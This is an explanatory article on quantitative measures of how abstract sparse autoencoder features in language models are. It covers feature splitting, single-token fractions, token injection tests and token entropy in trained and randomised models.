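# Quantitative measures of how abstract a dictionary feature is

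## What a dictionary feature is and why its abstractness needs a measure

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that splits the internal activity of a language model into parts a person can inspect. Each part is a feature, and the full set that one SAE learns is its dictionary, which can hold a few hundred features or tens of millions. Some features fire on one word, such as "the", while others fire on an idea, such as a particular bridge, whether the text about it is in English or Korean. Researchers usually describe the second kind as more abstract, and at first they supported this mostly with examples. Later, numerical measures of abstractness gave a value to a feature or a whole dictionary, so researchers could test whether abstract features become more common in deeper layers, larger models or larger dictionaries.

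### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, the entries of a fixed vocabulary. A common English word is usually one token, while a rare word, or a single character from another script, can take two or more. The model turns every token into a vector (a list of numbers) and then updates that vector layer by layer. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, a layer has two blocks. The attention block brings in information from earlier positions in the text. The MLP block, short for multilayer perceptron, then works on each position separately. Both blocks add their output to the vector they have read, so if $x$ is the vector at one position before a layer, the layer computes

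$$x' = x + \text{attention}(x), \qquad x'' = x' + \text{MLP}(x'),$$

where the attention term also depends on the vectors at earlier positions. This running vector is the residual stream. After the last layer the model converts it into a score for every token that might come next.

An SAE can take as input either the residual stream or the MLP activations, which are the values of the individual units (neurons) inside an MLP block. A neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes neurons hard to interpret one at a time. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model represents more features than it has neurons, and that each feature has its own direction in activation space, that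 is, its own mixture of neurons. An SAE is an attempt to recover those directions.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ with $n$ entries into a longer vector $\mathbf{f}$ with $m$ entries, one for each feature. The decoder tries to rebuild $\mathbf{x}$ from $\mathbf{f}$. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used,

$$\mathbf{f} = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_d) + \mathbf{b}_e\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_d\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_d .$$

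$W_e$ and $W_d$ are weight matrices and the two $\mathbf{b}$ terms are constant offsets, all of which the SAE learns. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Column $i$ of $W_d$ is the direction of feature $i$, and the number $f_i$ is how strongly that feature fires on the token in question. Training minimises the average over many tokens of

$$\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i .$$

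The left term is the reconstruction error. The right term penalizes activity and pushes most entries of $\mathbf{f}$ to zero, which is what "sparse" means here. The number of features $m$ is the dictionary size, or width, and L0 is the average number of features active on one input. Later designs, several of which *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) covers, enforce sparsity in other ways. TopK, for example, sets all but the $k$ largest activations to zero.

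A made-up case with two-number activations and three features shows the mechanism. Let the direction $(1, 0)$ stand for the word "the", $(0, 1)$ for mathematical text, and $(0.6, 0.8)$ for "the" inside mathematical text. Let the encoder rows for these features be $(1, -0.75)$, $(-4/3, 1)$ and $(3, 4)$, with offsets 0, 0 and −8, and let $\mathbf{b}_d$ be zero. The model reads "the" in the middle of a proof, and the activation is $(1.2, 1.6)$. The encoder computes:

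- "the": $1.2 - 1.2 = 0$
- mathematical text: $-1.6 + 1.6 = 0$
- "the" in mathematical text: $3.6 + 6.4 - 8 = 2$

So $\mathbf{f} = (0, 0, 2)$, and the decoder returns $2 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6)$, which reproduces the vector exactly with one active feature. A dictionary without the combined feature could also rebuild the vector exactly, from 1.2 of "the" and 1.6 of "mathematical text", but that code has two active features and a penalty of $2.8\lambda$ instead of $2\lambda$. The sparsity penalty by itself therefore favors a narrow, combined feature over two general ones.

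### The one-layer model, 2023

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic used a one-layer transformer, about the smallest that still has an MLP block. It had a residual stream of 128 numbers and 512 MLP neurons, and they trained it on 100 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text. They then trained SAEs with dictionary sizes from 512 to 131,072 on its MLP activations from 8 billion token positions.

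Bricken and colleagues found many features that respond to a kind of text. One fires on DNA sequences, another on Arabic script, another on base64 (a way of writing binary data as letters and digits). They were more struck by how many features respond to one token in one context, such as "the" in mathematics or "<" in HTML. One of the larger dictionaries had over a hundred features that mainly respond to "the", each in different surroundings. These features also became narrower as dictionaries grew, which they call feature splitting. With 512 features, there was one for "the" in mathematical prose, and it raised the model's scores for next words like "denominator" and "theorem". With 16,384, there was one for "the" in writing about machine learning, and it raised the scores for "dataset" and "classifier".

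The small dictionaries also contained features that fire on a single token, apparently on every instance of it. Another early work, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), reports similar features, including some that fire only on periods or only on apostrophes. The apostrophe features differ by context, with one for words like "I'll" and another for words like "don't".

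Bricken and colleagues consider two explanations for why a dictionary would hold hundreds of versions of "the" instead of one "the" feature plus one feature per topic. One is that the SAE creates the pattern, because the penalty favours a combined feature, as in the made-up example above. The other is that the model itself represents the combinations. If it stored "the" and "physics" separately, it could only add a boost for words that follow "the" to a boost for words common in physics, whereas a dedicated combination allows a sharper prediction. They thought the second explanation was at least partly true. Under either explanation, a count of token-in-context features partly reflects how strongly the SAE's training encouraged sparsity.

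Besides token features, the one-layer dictionaries had features for places such as Australia and Canada, and one for text about fantasy games.

### Claude 3 Sonnet, 2024

Eight months later, the same group applied the method to a production model in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024). They trained SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized model at the time, whose exact size the company has not disclosed. The three dictionaries had 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 features. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the features never fired on a sample of ten million tokens, leaving roughly 12 million live ones.

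Templeton and colleagues report as one of their main results that the features are "highly abstract: multilingual, multimodal, and generalizing between concrete and abstract references". The best-known example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. It had the highest average activation of any feature on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in each of several languages, including Korean, Russian and Greek. It also fires on photographs of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text.

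A feature for errors in code fires on a misspelled variable name in Python, on similar bugs in C and Scheme, and on division by zero, where nothing is misspelled. It does not fire on typos in English prose, so it is not a general typo detector. Another feature fires on the name of a function if the function performs addition, but not if a function with the same name performs multiplication. It also fires when the function only calls another function that adds.

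The same dictionaries also have many less abstract features. When the model reads *John says, "I want to be alone right now." John feels*, the most active feature (excluding some that fire on the start-of-text marker) represents the need or desire to be alone. The next most active features are one for "be" in phrases like "want to be" and one for the word "alone". All three are in one dictionary, at one layer of one model. Whatever makes a feature abstract therefore varies a great deal within a single dictionary, so comparing two dictionaries means comparing two wide distributions.

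### What changed between the two studies

Features in small models may well respond to tokens and those in large models to ideas, but the two papers cannot show this because almost everything differed between their studies. Templeton and colleagues write that the one-layer features "reflected a very shallow knowledge of the world", and they expected more depth from Sonnet because it is larger and more sophisticated.

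| | 2023 dictionaries | 2024 dictionaries |
|---|---|---|
| Model | one-layer transformer, built for research | Claude 3 Sonnet, a finetuned production model |
| Layer | the only one | halfway through the model |
| Site | MLP activations | residual stream |
| Dictionary size | 512 to 131,072 | about 1, 4 and 34 million |
| Text for training the SAE | the Pile | a mixture close to Sonnet's own training text |

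Depth matters because the one-layer model has only one round of attention before its MLP block, while the middle of a large model comes after many. Templeton and colleagues chose the middle layer partly because they expected to find abstract features there, so their choice already favoured finding them. The site matters too, since the residual stream holds the sum of the outputs of every earlier layer, whereas MLP activations come from one block.

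How often a concept appears in the training text affects whether it gets its own feature. In the Sonnet dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of getting one once its frequency in the text came close to one over the number of live features. An SAE is unlikely to have a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge if the bridge rarely appears in its training text, even when the model represents the bridge well.

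Dictionary size is the one factor that both papers varied while holding the model and layer fixed. Larger dictionaries tend to split features into more specific ones. One base64 feature in a dictionary of 512 features became three at 4,096 and many more at 16,384, and a "San Francisco" feature in the 1-million dictionary became two in the next larger dictionary and eleven in the largest. Larger dictionaries also pick up concepts that smaller ones missed, such as a group of earthquake features with no counterpart in the 1-million dictionary. It therefore isn't obvious in advance whether average abstractness would rise or fall as the dictionary grows.

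Abstract features are not necessarily concentrated in deep layers. *ScopeSAE* (2026), which selects the layers that matter for each feature, found that 74.7% of the layers selected for features representing a concept across several words were shallow. For token-level and syntactic features, deep layers had the largest share, at 40.1%. These figures depend on how the method selects layers, but they contradict what most people would guess. The choice of SAE can also matter as much as the choice of model. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026), an analysis of 3.9 million features from six models, reports larger differences between families of SAEs than between model scales within one family. Separating the effects of layer, SAE and model requires changing one at a time.

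### Why labels and steering do not settle the matter

Neither paper counted how many of its features were abstract. Both acknowledge that they chose their showcase features for being easy to analyse. Each also scored a random sample of features, but for interpretability, meaning how well a short description predicts where the feature fires.

A feature can be easier to interpret because it is less abstract, as an experiment by Bricken and colleagues shows. They shuffled the weights of their trained model, which destroys whatever it had learned, and trained a dictionary on the shuffled model. They then had a language model, Claude, describe each feature and predict its activations from that description. The features of the shuffled model got a higher median score than those of the real one, because many of them fire on only one token, and a description like "fires on the word *span*" is easy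 to get right. Human judgement, which also took into account what the features do to the model's output, favoured the real model. Templeton and colleagues instead had Claude 3 Opus rate from 0 to 3 how well a stretch of text matched a feature's description, and a feature for the word "alone" can score a 3 on that scale as easily as a feature for loneliness.

Steering is the other common test. Researchers force a feature to a high value and watch what the model writes. When they set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its normal maximum, Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. This is good evidence that the feature affects the output, but weak evidence about how abstract it is. *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (Lin, Sondhi and Qi, 2026) describes a feature that makes a reasoning model recheck its work. The same behavior could come from a feature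 that represents uncertainty or from one that just makes the token "Wait" more likely, after which the model continues as it usually does after that token.

### Four meanings of "abstract"

"Abstract" has at least four meanings in this literature, and a feature can be abstract in one sense without being abstract in the others.

The easiest measure to compute is the variety of tokens a feature fires on, since this only requires recording where the feature fires. A feature that fires only on "alone" is at the bottom of this scale, and one that fires on thousands of vocabulary entries is near the top.

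People often use "abstract" in another sense, to mean that a feature still fires when the same content appears in another language, another script or other words. The Golden Gate Bridge feature impressed readers by being abstract in this sense. Testing for it requires texts with matching content, and each kind of change has to be tested separately, because a feature might fire on a French translation but not on a Russian one, where the alphabet changes too. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) separates language, script and wording for this reason.

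A feature can also be abstract in that it depends on context beyond the current token. The hundred-odd "the" features are highly abstract in this sense, even though each responds mainly to a single token and so scores close to the minimum on variety of tokens. Which of them fires can't be predicted from the word "the" alone, because it depends on whether the surrounding text is about topology or cookery. Lin and colleagues build their measure on this idea.

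Abstractness can also mean breadth, the sense in which "animal" is more abstract than "Labrador". Psycholinguists call this scale specificity and distinguish it from concreteness, which is about whether a thing can be seen or touched. Bolognesi, Burgers and Caselli (2020), in *On abstraction*, treat the two as separate variables in a study of more than 13,000 nouns. For example, "justice" and "banana" differ in concreteness, while "furniture" and "rocking chair" differ in specificity. Bolognesi (2025), in *Beyond concreteness*, points out that abstract words also vary in specificity, since "restorative justice" is more specific than "justice". When Templeton and colleagues describe features that cover both concrete and abstract references, such as one that fires on insecure code and on general discussion of security flaws, they are referring to concreteness, not breadth.

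The breadth of a dictionary feature is naturally defined by set inclusion. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026), one concept is more specific than another if its cases are a subset of the other's, as mammals are of animals. Features in real dictionaries don't always nest this way. A text about a dog ought to activate both "animal" and "dog", but the sparsity penalty applies to both activations. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) describes the known result that the sparse autoencoder may learn "dog" and "animal except dog", with no feature that covers all animals. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) tries to prevent this with an architecture in which a specific feature such as "corgi" can activate only when the general feature "dog" is active.

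The Arabic script feature from the one-layer model shows how much these senses can differ. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. The feature responds to a wide variety of tokens in at least three languages, since Farsi and Urdu also use the script. It is therefore highly abstract by a count of tokens, and it would also score highly on a careless test of sharing across languages. But the feature tracks how the text is written. Writing the same Arabic sentence in Latin letters keeps every word and its meaning but leaves no Arabic script for the feature to detect. The Golden Gate Bridge feature is close to the reverse. It carries over from English to Korean and from text to photographs, but it represents a very narrow concept, a single bridge in California.

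## Features tied to a single token: a clinical model, GPT-2 and Gemma 3

If we judge how abstract a dictionary is by the variety of tokens its features fire on, the simplest measure is the number of features that fire on only one vocabulary entry. Let $a_i(t)$ be the total activation of feature $i$ over all occurrences of token $t$ in a corpus. Under the strict definition, feature $i$ is single-token if $a_i(t) > 0$ for exactly one token $t$. The single-token fraction is the number of such features divided by the number that fire at all.

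The strict definition is fragile, because one stray activation on a second token is enough to disqualify a feature. A softer measure, token concentration, is the share of a feature's activation that falls on a small set $T_i$ of the tokens it responds to most:

$$C_i = \frac{\sum_{t \in T_i} a_i(t)}{\sum_t a_i(t)} .$$

A feature counts as token-dependent if $C_i$ exceeds a threshold such as 0.5. Suppose a feature fires 90 times on "alone" with strength 2 and 10 times on "lonely" with strength 1. It fails the strict test, but "alone" accounts for 180 of its 190 units of activation, a concentration of 0.95. The score depends heavily on the size of $T_i$. With 30 tokens in the set, a feature for the names of the months would score close to 1, although it responds to a dozen different words.

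### A model of patient records

Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, measured the single-token fraction at two depths of one model. The model, FlatASCEND, is a transformer with 14.5 million parameters and eight layers, and it predicts the next event in a patient's record instead of the next word. Each token is one event, such as a diagnosis of sepsis, a prescription for metformin, or a blood test result in the top fifth of its range. They trained TopK SAEs with 3,072 features, 16 of them active at a time, at ten points from the input to the output. These are the results for INSPECT, a dataset of 19,000 outpatients:

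| | Layer 0 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Features that fire on one token type | 45.7% | 0.5% |
| Mean number of token types per feature | 2.9 | 29.9 |
| Features confined to one clinical category | 85.3% | 4.4% |
| Features that reappear across three random seeds | 42.3% | 21.0% |

Layer 0 is the model's input, before attention has added information from earlier events, so a feature there can respond to little except the current token. Layer 6 was the layer the SAEs reconstructed least accurately. The comparison is therefore between two extremes, and it doesn't show how gradually features change between them.

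An average layer-6 feature fires on 29.9 token types, which is a lot for this model because the dataset's vocabulary has only 220 entries. That is about 14% of the vocabulary, and the same share of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would be about 6,800, so the mean can't be compared with a count from a model of English.

Some features that fail the strict single-token test still fire mostly on one token. At layer 6 of the same model on MIMIC-IV, an intensive care dataset, one feature has 84% of its activations on the blood thinner warfarin and the rest on related events, such as other blood thinners and the test doctors use to monitor them. So the fall to 0.5% probably overstates how completely token-bound features disappear. Other features do combine events. One fires on high troponin (a sign of heart damage), a high white cell count and electrolyte replacement.

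For the last row of the table, Sainsbury and colleagues trained the SAEs three times with different random starting weights. They matched features across runs by the similarity of their directions, and counted a feature as reproduced if the cosine similarity was above 0.7 in every pair of runs. Only about one in five layer-6 features passed, so a single feature from one run is weak evidence about what the model represents. The fraction of token-bound features could still be similar across runs even if the features themselves differ, but they did not formally measure how much their results vary from seed to seed.

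### Testing tokens on their own in GPT-2

A corpus count shows which tokens a feature fires on, but not whether the token alone is enough to make it fire. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, tested this in GPT-2 small, an early language model with 124 million parameters and 12 layers. They gave the model each vocabulary entry, preceded only by the start-of-text marker, and recorded which features from the public RES-JB dictionary fired at layer 8.

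Of the dictionary's features, 76% fire on at least one lone token. This includes any feature that fires on hundreds of lone tokens, so 76% is not the share of single-token features. Among the features that fire on a lone token, the one with the strongest response matched a token the feature fires on in longer prompts in 39% of cases, and at least one of the lone tokens matched in 66%. As shares of the whole dictionary, these are about 30% and 50%.

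Dooms and Wilhelm estimate that between 35% and 45% of the features mainly reconstruct common single tokens. They also labelled the first 21 features by hand. Nine respond to one token, such as "told" or "example", and four more respond to a small group of tokens, such as "weeks", "months" and "years".

The remaining 24% of the dictionary did not fire on any lone token. According to a companion post, also titled *Tokenized SAEs*, about the same share does not respond to any short sequence of tokens either. Dooms and Wilhelm tried the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens and found that the features that did not fire behave in semantically more interesting ways. They suggest that these features depend on information that attention has collected from further back in the text. The post also says that a feature may simply be sensitive to position. A lone token always comes right after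 the start marker, so a feature that fires only late in a text would not fire on one, whatever the feature represents.

Dooms and Wilhelm think that token features are common because of what the SAE sees in training. The activation at a position tends to resemble the activation that its last token produces alone, even in late layers, and some short sequences occur more than a million times as often as others. An SAE can therefore reduce its error a lot by memorising common tokens. To remove that incentive, they added a learned vector $\mathbf{w}_t$ for each token $t$ to the decoder:

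$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_d\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_d + \mathbf{w}_t .$$

The new vector supplies the part of the activation that comes from the current token, so the features can represent the rest. In the resulting dictionaries, fewer than 5% of features fired strongly on any lone token. GPT-2 was the same throughout, so the fraction of single-token features can depend heavily on how the SAE was built. Dooms and Wilhelm also rated 20 features from each dictionary blind, on a scale from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep semantics). The mean rating for TopK dictionaries rose from 1.7 to 3.0 with the extra vectors, though 20 features is a small sample.

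### Supposed reasoning features in Gemma 3

Single tokens can also explain features that look much more abstract. Researchers often look for "reasoning features" by comparing activations on step-by-step solutions and ordinary text, then keeping the features that differ most. But step-by-step solutions contain a lot of words like "wait" and "therefore", so a feature that detects "wait" would easily pass this test. Ma, Liang and colleagues checked how often this happens in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026).

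Their main models were two sizes of Gemma 3, Google's family of open models, and a version of Llama trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The reasoning text came from s1K, which has 1,000 difficult mathematics problems with worked solutions, and General Inquiry, which has 6,000 questions from many fields. For each layer and dataset, they ranked all features by Cohen's $d$ and kept the top 100. Cohen's $d$ is the difference between a feature's mean activations on reasoning and ordinary text, divided by the pooled standard deviation.

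They then measured token concentration, with $T_i$ as the 30 tokens with the highest mean activation, and counted a feature as highly token-dependent if its concentration was above 0.5. This measure is still correlational, because a token that is common in reasoning text might only accompany whatever makes the feature fire. To test causation, they used token injection, inserting three of a feature's top tokens into 64-token passages of ordinary text and comparing 500 of these passages with 500 that had no insertions. They also tried short sequences of two or three tokens, and used whichever of eight insertion methods had the largest effect. The injection columns below give the percentage of features whose activation rose by at least 0.2 standard deviations.

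| Model and layer | High concentration, s1K | High concentration, General Inquiry | Injection effect, s1K | Injection effect, General Inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 17 | 41% | 73% | 79% | 83% |
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 22 | 30% | 73% | 45% | 56% |
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 27 | 41% | 78% | 75% | 64% |
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 17 | 32% | 63% | 90% | 79% |
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 22 | 47% | 69% | 90% | 78% |
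| Gemma 3 4B, layer 27 | 48% | 71% | 89% | 72% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Llama 8B, layer 19 | 52% | 69% | 77% | 59% |

Concentration and injection often give different results. Concentration is higher on General Inquiry in all seven rows, while injection affects more features on s1K in five of them. At layer 17 of the 4B model on s1K, only 32% of the features are highly concentrated, but 90% respond to injected tokens. Low concentration is therefore poor evidence that a feature needs more than a few words to fire. The two datasets also select mostly different features, with between 11 and 32 of the top 100 in common in the Gemma 3 models, so a difference between the columns reflects both the text and the selection of features.

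An increase of 0.2 standard deviations is small by the usual convention. At a threshold of 0.8, between 23% and 66% of features respond, compared with between 1% and 8% in the older Gemma 2 models, where weaker effects are still common. At layer 22 of the 12B model on s1K, injection raised the mean activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 on reasoning text. The median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on reasoning text, so the match is less close for a typical feature than the means suggest.

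None of these percentages describes a whole dictionary. The 100 features are about 0.6% of the 16,384 in each Gemma dictionary, and the selection favours features that detect words typical of worked solutions, so a random sample could give a very different result. In the 4B model, Ma and colleagues also found lower concentration in the middle layers than in the early or late ones. If that holds in general, the number of tokens a feature depends on does not increase steadily with depth.

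They also give a mathematical reason to expect such features. Suppose the activation on reasoning text is $\mathbf{h} = a\mathbf{v} + b\mathbf{g}$, where $\mathbf{v}$ is the direction of a recurring cue such as "wait", and $\mathbf{g}$ is random variation spread evenly over $n$ other directions, with an expected squared length of 1. The dictionary has a feature for every direction, all at right angles. With a sparsity penalty $\lambda$, the best code keeps $\max(a - \lambda/2,\, 0)$ of the cue. The expected energy (squared length) that it keeps of the rest is at most

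$$b^2\,\frac{2\varphi(u)}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{n}}{2b},$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. For $a = b = 1$, $\lambda = 0.4$ and $n = 100$, the code keeps 80% of the cue's strength and at most about 5% of the energy in everything else. Real dictionaries are not this tidy, but the result shows how an SAE can lose most of a varied behavior and keep the word that goes with it.

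Features that passed the injection test were not necessarily abstract either. Ma and colleagues used another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to propose what each of these features detects, then to write ordinary text meant to activate the feature and reworded reasoning text meant not to. They examined 248 features from the main models and classified none as a genuine reasoning feature. One of them depends on many tokens, but it tracks a style of writing. It fired on a sticker-counting problem that began with "Initially, I need to", and on a description of stocking a break room with coffee, as long as the description used words like "first", "effectively" and "thoroughly". It did not fire when the sticker problem was solved in plainer prose.

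### What changes the number without changing abstractness

The choice of threshold alone can change a count by a factor of almost 90. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* counts single-token features in the RES-JB dictionaries of GPT-2. Its main definition is based on a feature's 20 top activating tokens. The second-highest activation must be at least 30% below the highest, one word and its variants must make up at least 60% of the 20 tokens, and the token must be a complete word. Across all 12 layers, 364 features pass. Without the complete-word rule, 4,227 pass, and over the full range of settings the count goes from 148 to 12,847. The reported 1.48% is the 364 features from 12 layers divided by the size of one layer's dictionary. The 364 features are 0.12% of all 294,912.

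At layer 8, only one feature passes the main definition, although Dooms and Wilhelm labelled nine of the first 21 features at that layer as single-token. The rule about the highest activations may explain part of the gap, because as written it would exclude a feature that fires about equally strongly on every instance of "told".

The paper finds 331 of the 364 features in layer 0, which fits the steep fall in the clinical model. Its counts for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 are much flatter, with 82 features in layer 0 and between 99 and 157 in each of the next eleven layers, but this is partly because they come from a different test. That test compares a feature's direction with the model's vectors for each token and accepts only features above the 99th percentile of their own layer, so no layer can have much more than 1% of its features accepted.

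Whether a feature counts as single-token also depends on the minimum activation that counts as firing. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* shows an apostrophe feature whose strong activations are nearly all on apostrophes, while some weak ones are on other punctuation. Ignoring the weak activations would make this feature single-token. Token entropy uses the whole distribution over tokens, so it needs no cut-off on the share of activation, but it still depends on which activations count.

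A small corpus makes rare features look single-token. A feature that has fired only once is single-token by definition. If 90% of a feature's firings are on one word, the chance that five firings are all on that word is $0.9^5$, or 59%. With 50 firings the chance is 0.5%. Rare features are common in large dictionaries, so a fair comparison needs a minimum number of firings, or an equal number sampled from each feature. Dictionary size also directly affects the fraction of single-token features, since features in larger dictionaries tend to respond to fewer lone tokens.

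The number of tokens a feature fires on depends on the tokenizer, which defines the vocabulary. GPT-2 has separate tokens for "the", "The" and the same words with a space in front, so a feature for one English word can fire on four tokens. One version of the clinical model's vocabulary has a token for each of six classes of medication, and another replaces these with tokens for 33 individual drugs. A feature for blood thinners in general could be single-token in the first version and multi-token in the second, even though it represents the same thing in both.

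Some features, such as the many "the" features in the one-layer model, need both a token and a context, and a token count ignores the context. In the discussion under the *Tokenized SAEs* post, Dooms and Wilhelm describe a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature that fires on "Golden", "Gate" and "Bridge", each only after suitable text. It is tied to three tokens, but a test on lone tokens could miss it. They tried to measure how much context a feature needs by taking the text where it fires most strongly and counting how many of the last tokens it needs to fire at all, or to reach 90% of its maximum. At layer 5 of GPT-2, a few tokens were enough to make the features fire, while at layer 10 some needed longer stretches.

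## Token entropy in trained and randomly initialised Pythia models

Token entropy is low if a feature's activation falls on one vocabulary entry and high if it spreads over many. It is continuous, so unlike a count of single-token features, it needs no cut-off for how concentrated a feature must be. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, used it to compare dictionaries from trained language models with dictionaries from models with random weights. A random model has learned nothing about language, so a good measure of abstractness should give different values for the two kinds of dictionary.

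### How to compute token entropy

Heap and colleagues start from a feature's top activations, the same passages that a language model reads to write a label for the feature. Let $a_i(t)$ now be the total activation of feature $i$ on token $t$ in those passages only. Dividing by the total over all tokens gives a probability distribution, and token entropy is the entropy of that distribution:

$$p_i(t) = \frac{a_i(t)}{\sum_{t'} a_i(t')}, \qquad H_i = -\sum_t p_i(t)\,\ln p_i(t).$$

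Entropy calculated with the natural logarithm is measured in nats. A feature that fires on only one token has an entropy of 0. If 90% of a feature's activation is on one token and 10% on another, the entropy is $-0.9\ln 0.9 - 0.1\ln 0.1 = 0.33$ nats. If the activation is spread equally over four tokens, the entropy is $\ln 4 = 1.39$ nats. $e^{H_i}$ is easier to interpret because it is the number of equally used tokens that would give the same entropy. The 90/10 split has 1.4 of these "effective tokens", and the equal split has 4.

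A feature's token entropy depends on whether strong activations count for more than weak ones. The earlier made-up feature, with 90 strong firings on "alone" and 10 weaker ones on "lonely", has an entropy of 0.21 nats (1.2 effective tokens) if tokens are weighted by total activation, and 0.33 nats if they are weighted by number of firings. Researchers have used both versions.

### Five versions of each model

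Pythia is a family of open language models built for research on how models change with size and training. Heap and colleagues used five of them, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream at every layer of the smallest models, every second layer of the 1-billion-parameter model and every fourth layer of the largest. They trained each SAE on 100 million tokens of RedPajama, a public text collection, with 32 active features per token. Each dictionary had 64 times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions, so dictionary size grew from 32,768 features for the smallest model to 262,144 for the largest. Comparisons between model sizes in this study are therefore also comparisons between dictionary sizes.

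The same procedure ran on five versions of each model:

| Version | What is random | Does a word always get the same input vector? | Auto-interpretation score | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | nothing | yes | well above chance | rises with depth |
| Re-randomised, with embeddings | all weights, drawn to match the mean and variance of each trained matrix | yes | close to trained in the larger models | low at all depths |
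| Re-randomised, without embeddings | the same, except for the trained input and output token vectors | yes | close to trained in the larger models | low at all depths |
| Step 0 | all weights, as they were before training began | yes | close to trained in the larger models | low at all depths |
| Noise control | the input vectors, drawn afresh for every occurrence of a word | no | near chance | high at all depths |

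For the auto-interpretation scores, Heap and colleagues sampled 100 features per dictionary and had Llama 3.1 70B write a label for each. The same model then judged whether the tokens marked in a passage were ones on which the feature fires. The score is the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the judge ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect judgement.

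In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped across layers. The gap was wider in the 70-million-parameter model, where features of the randomised versions scored relatively low. The randomised versions were also closer to the trained model than to the noise control on measures of how well the SAE rebuilds its input. The results were similar when some of the SAEs were trained on a billion tokens instead of 100 million, and when the dictionaries for the 160-million-parameter model had 16 to 128 times as many features as dimensions.

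Bricken and colleagues found the same problem in their shuffled one-layer model. Here it appears in models up to 32 layers deep, and single-token features again help to explain it. At layer 20 of a randomised 6.9-billion-parameter model, one feature fires on "Stark" in the names of the town Starkville, the company Stark Raving Solutions and the film character Tony Stark. Another, at layer 4, fires on "Christian" in both "Hans Christian Andersen" and "Christian leaders".

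Token entropy did distinguish the trained models from the randomised ones. In the trained models it rose with depth, so the top activations of a late-layer feature were less likely to be concentrated on one token. In the randomised models it was generally lower and did not rise with depth. The trend in the trained 1-billion-parameter model also appeared in SAEs trained on only a million tokens, which reconstructed their inputs much less accurately. This is some evidence that the trend comes from the model and doesn't require a carefully trained dictionary.

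### Why a random network has features to find

It may seem odd that an SAE can find anything tidy in a network with random weights. Suppose the vector at one position is $\mathbf{x} = D\mathbf{z} + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$, where $\mathbf{z}$ is a long list of concepts of which only a few are active, the columns of $D$ are their directions, and $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$ is a little noise. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

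$$W\mathbf{x} = (WD)\,\mathbf{z} + W\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}.$$

The directions have changed but the list $\mathbf{z}$ is the same, so the output is still a sum of a few active parts. An SAE can find these parts after the multiplication as well as before, provided that $W$ doesn't squash too many directions together.

A real network also has nonlinear steps. Heap and colleagues passed artificial data of this kind through a small random MLP, and the output still looked like a sum of a few active parts. When they fed in Gaussian noise instead, the output was nearly as easy to encode sparsely. A random network may therefore add sparse structure as well as preserve it, but Heap and colleagues do not determine which effect matters more in the Pythia results.

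In the randomised Pythia models, a position's token is probably its most consistent property. Every occurrence of "Stark" has the same input vector, even if that vector is random. The random layers pass it on without usefully combining it with the context, which would explain why entropy stays low. The noise control keeps all the layers' trained weights but gives "Stark" a different random vector each time, so a feature cannot activate consistently on the word.

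### High entropy can mean noise

The noise control had high token entropy at every depth, although its features are the least meaningful in the experiment. One layer 24 feature has top activations on "taxes", on the fragment "wi" in a line of garbled Polish, and on the fragment "rac" in the name of a protein. Its label lists function words, common words and nouns for various objects, a description that could fit almost any text.

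Two features that Heap and colleagues print as examples have nearly the same entropy. One, from layer 20 of the trained 6.9-billion model, fires on parts of surnames in passages about actresses, among them Lena Dunham, Angelina Jolie and Olivia Colman. Its entropy is 0.639 and its auto-interpretation score is 0.900. The other, from layer 12 of the noise control, has an entropy of 0.646 and a score of 0.525, barely better than guessing. (These values are presumably rescaled to run from 0 to 1. In nats, 0.646 would mean fewer than two effective tokens, but the control features shown in detail fire on a different token in each of their top passages.)

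Token entropy and description scores are more useful together than either is alone. In the randomised models, features with higher entropy tended to have worse scores, so the features that were easy to label were mostly tied to a particular token. In the noise control, entropy was high and scores were low, with no visible relation between them. Only the trained model had features with both high entropy and high scores, meaning that they fire on many different tokens and a short description still predicts where.

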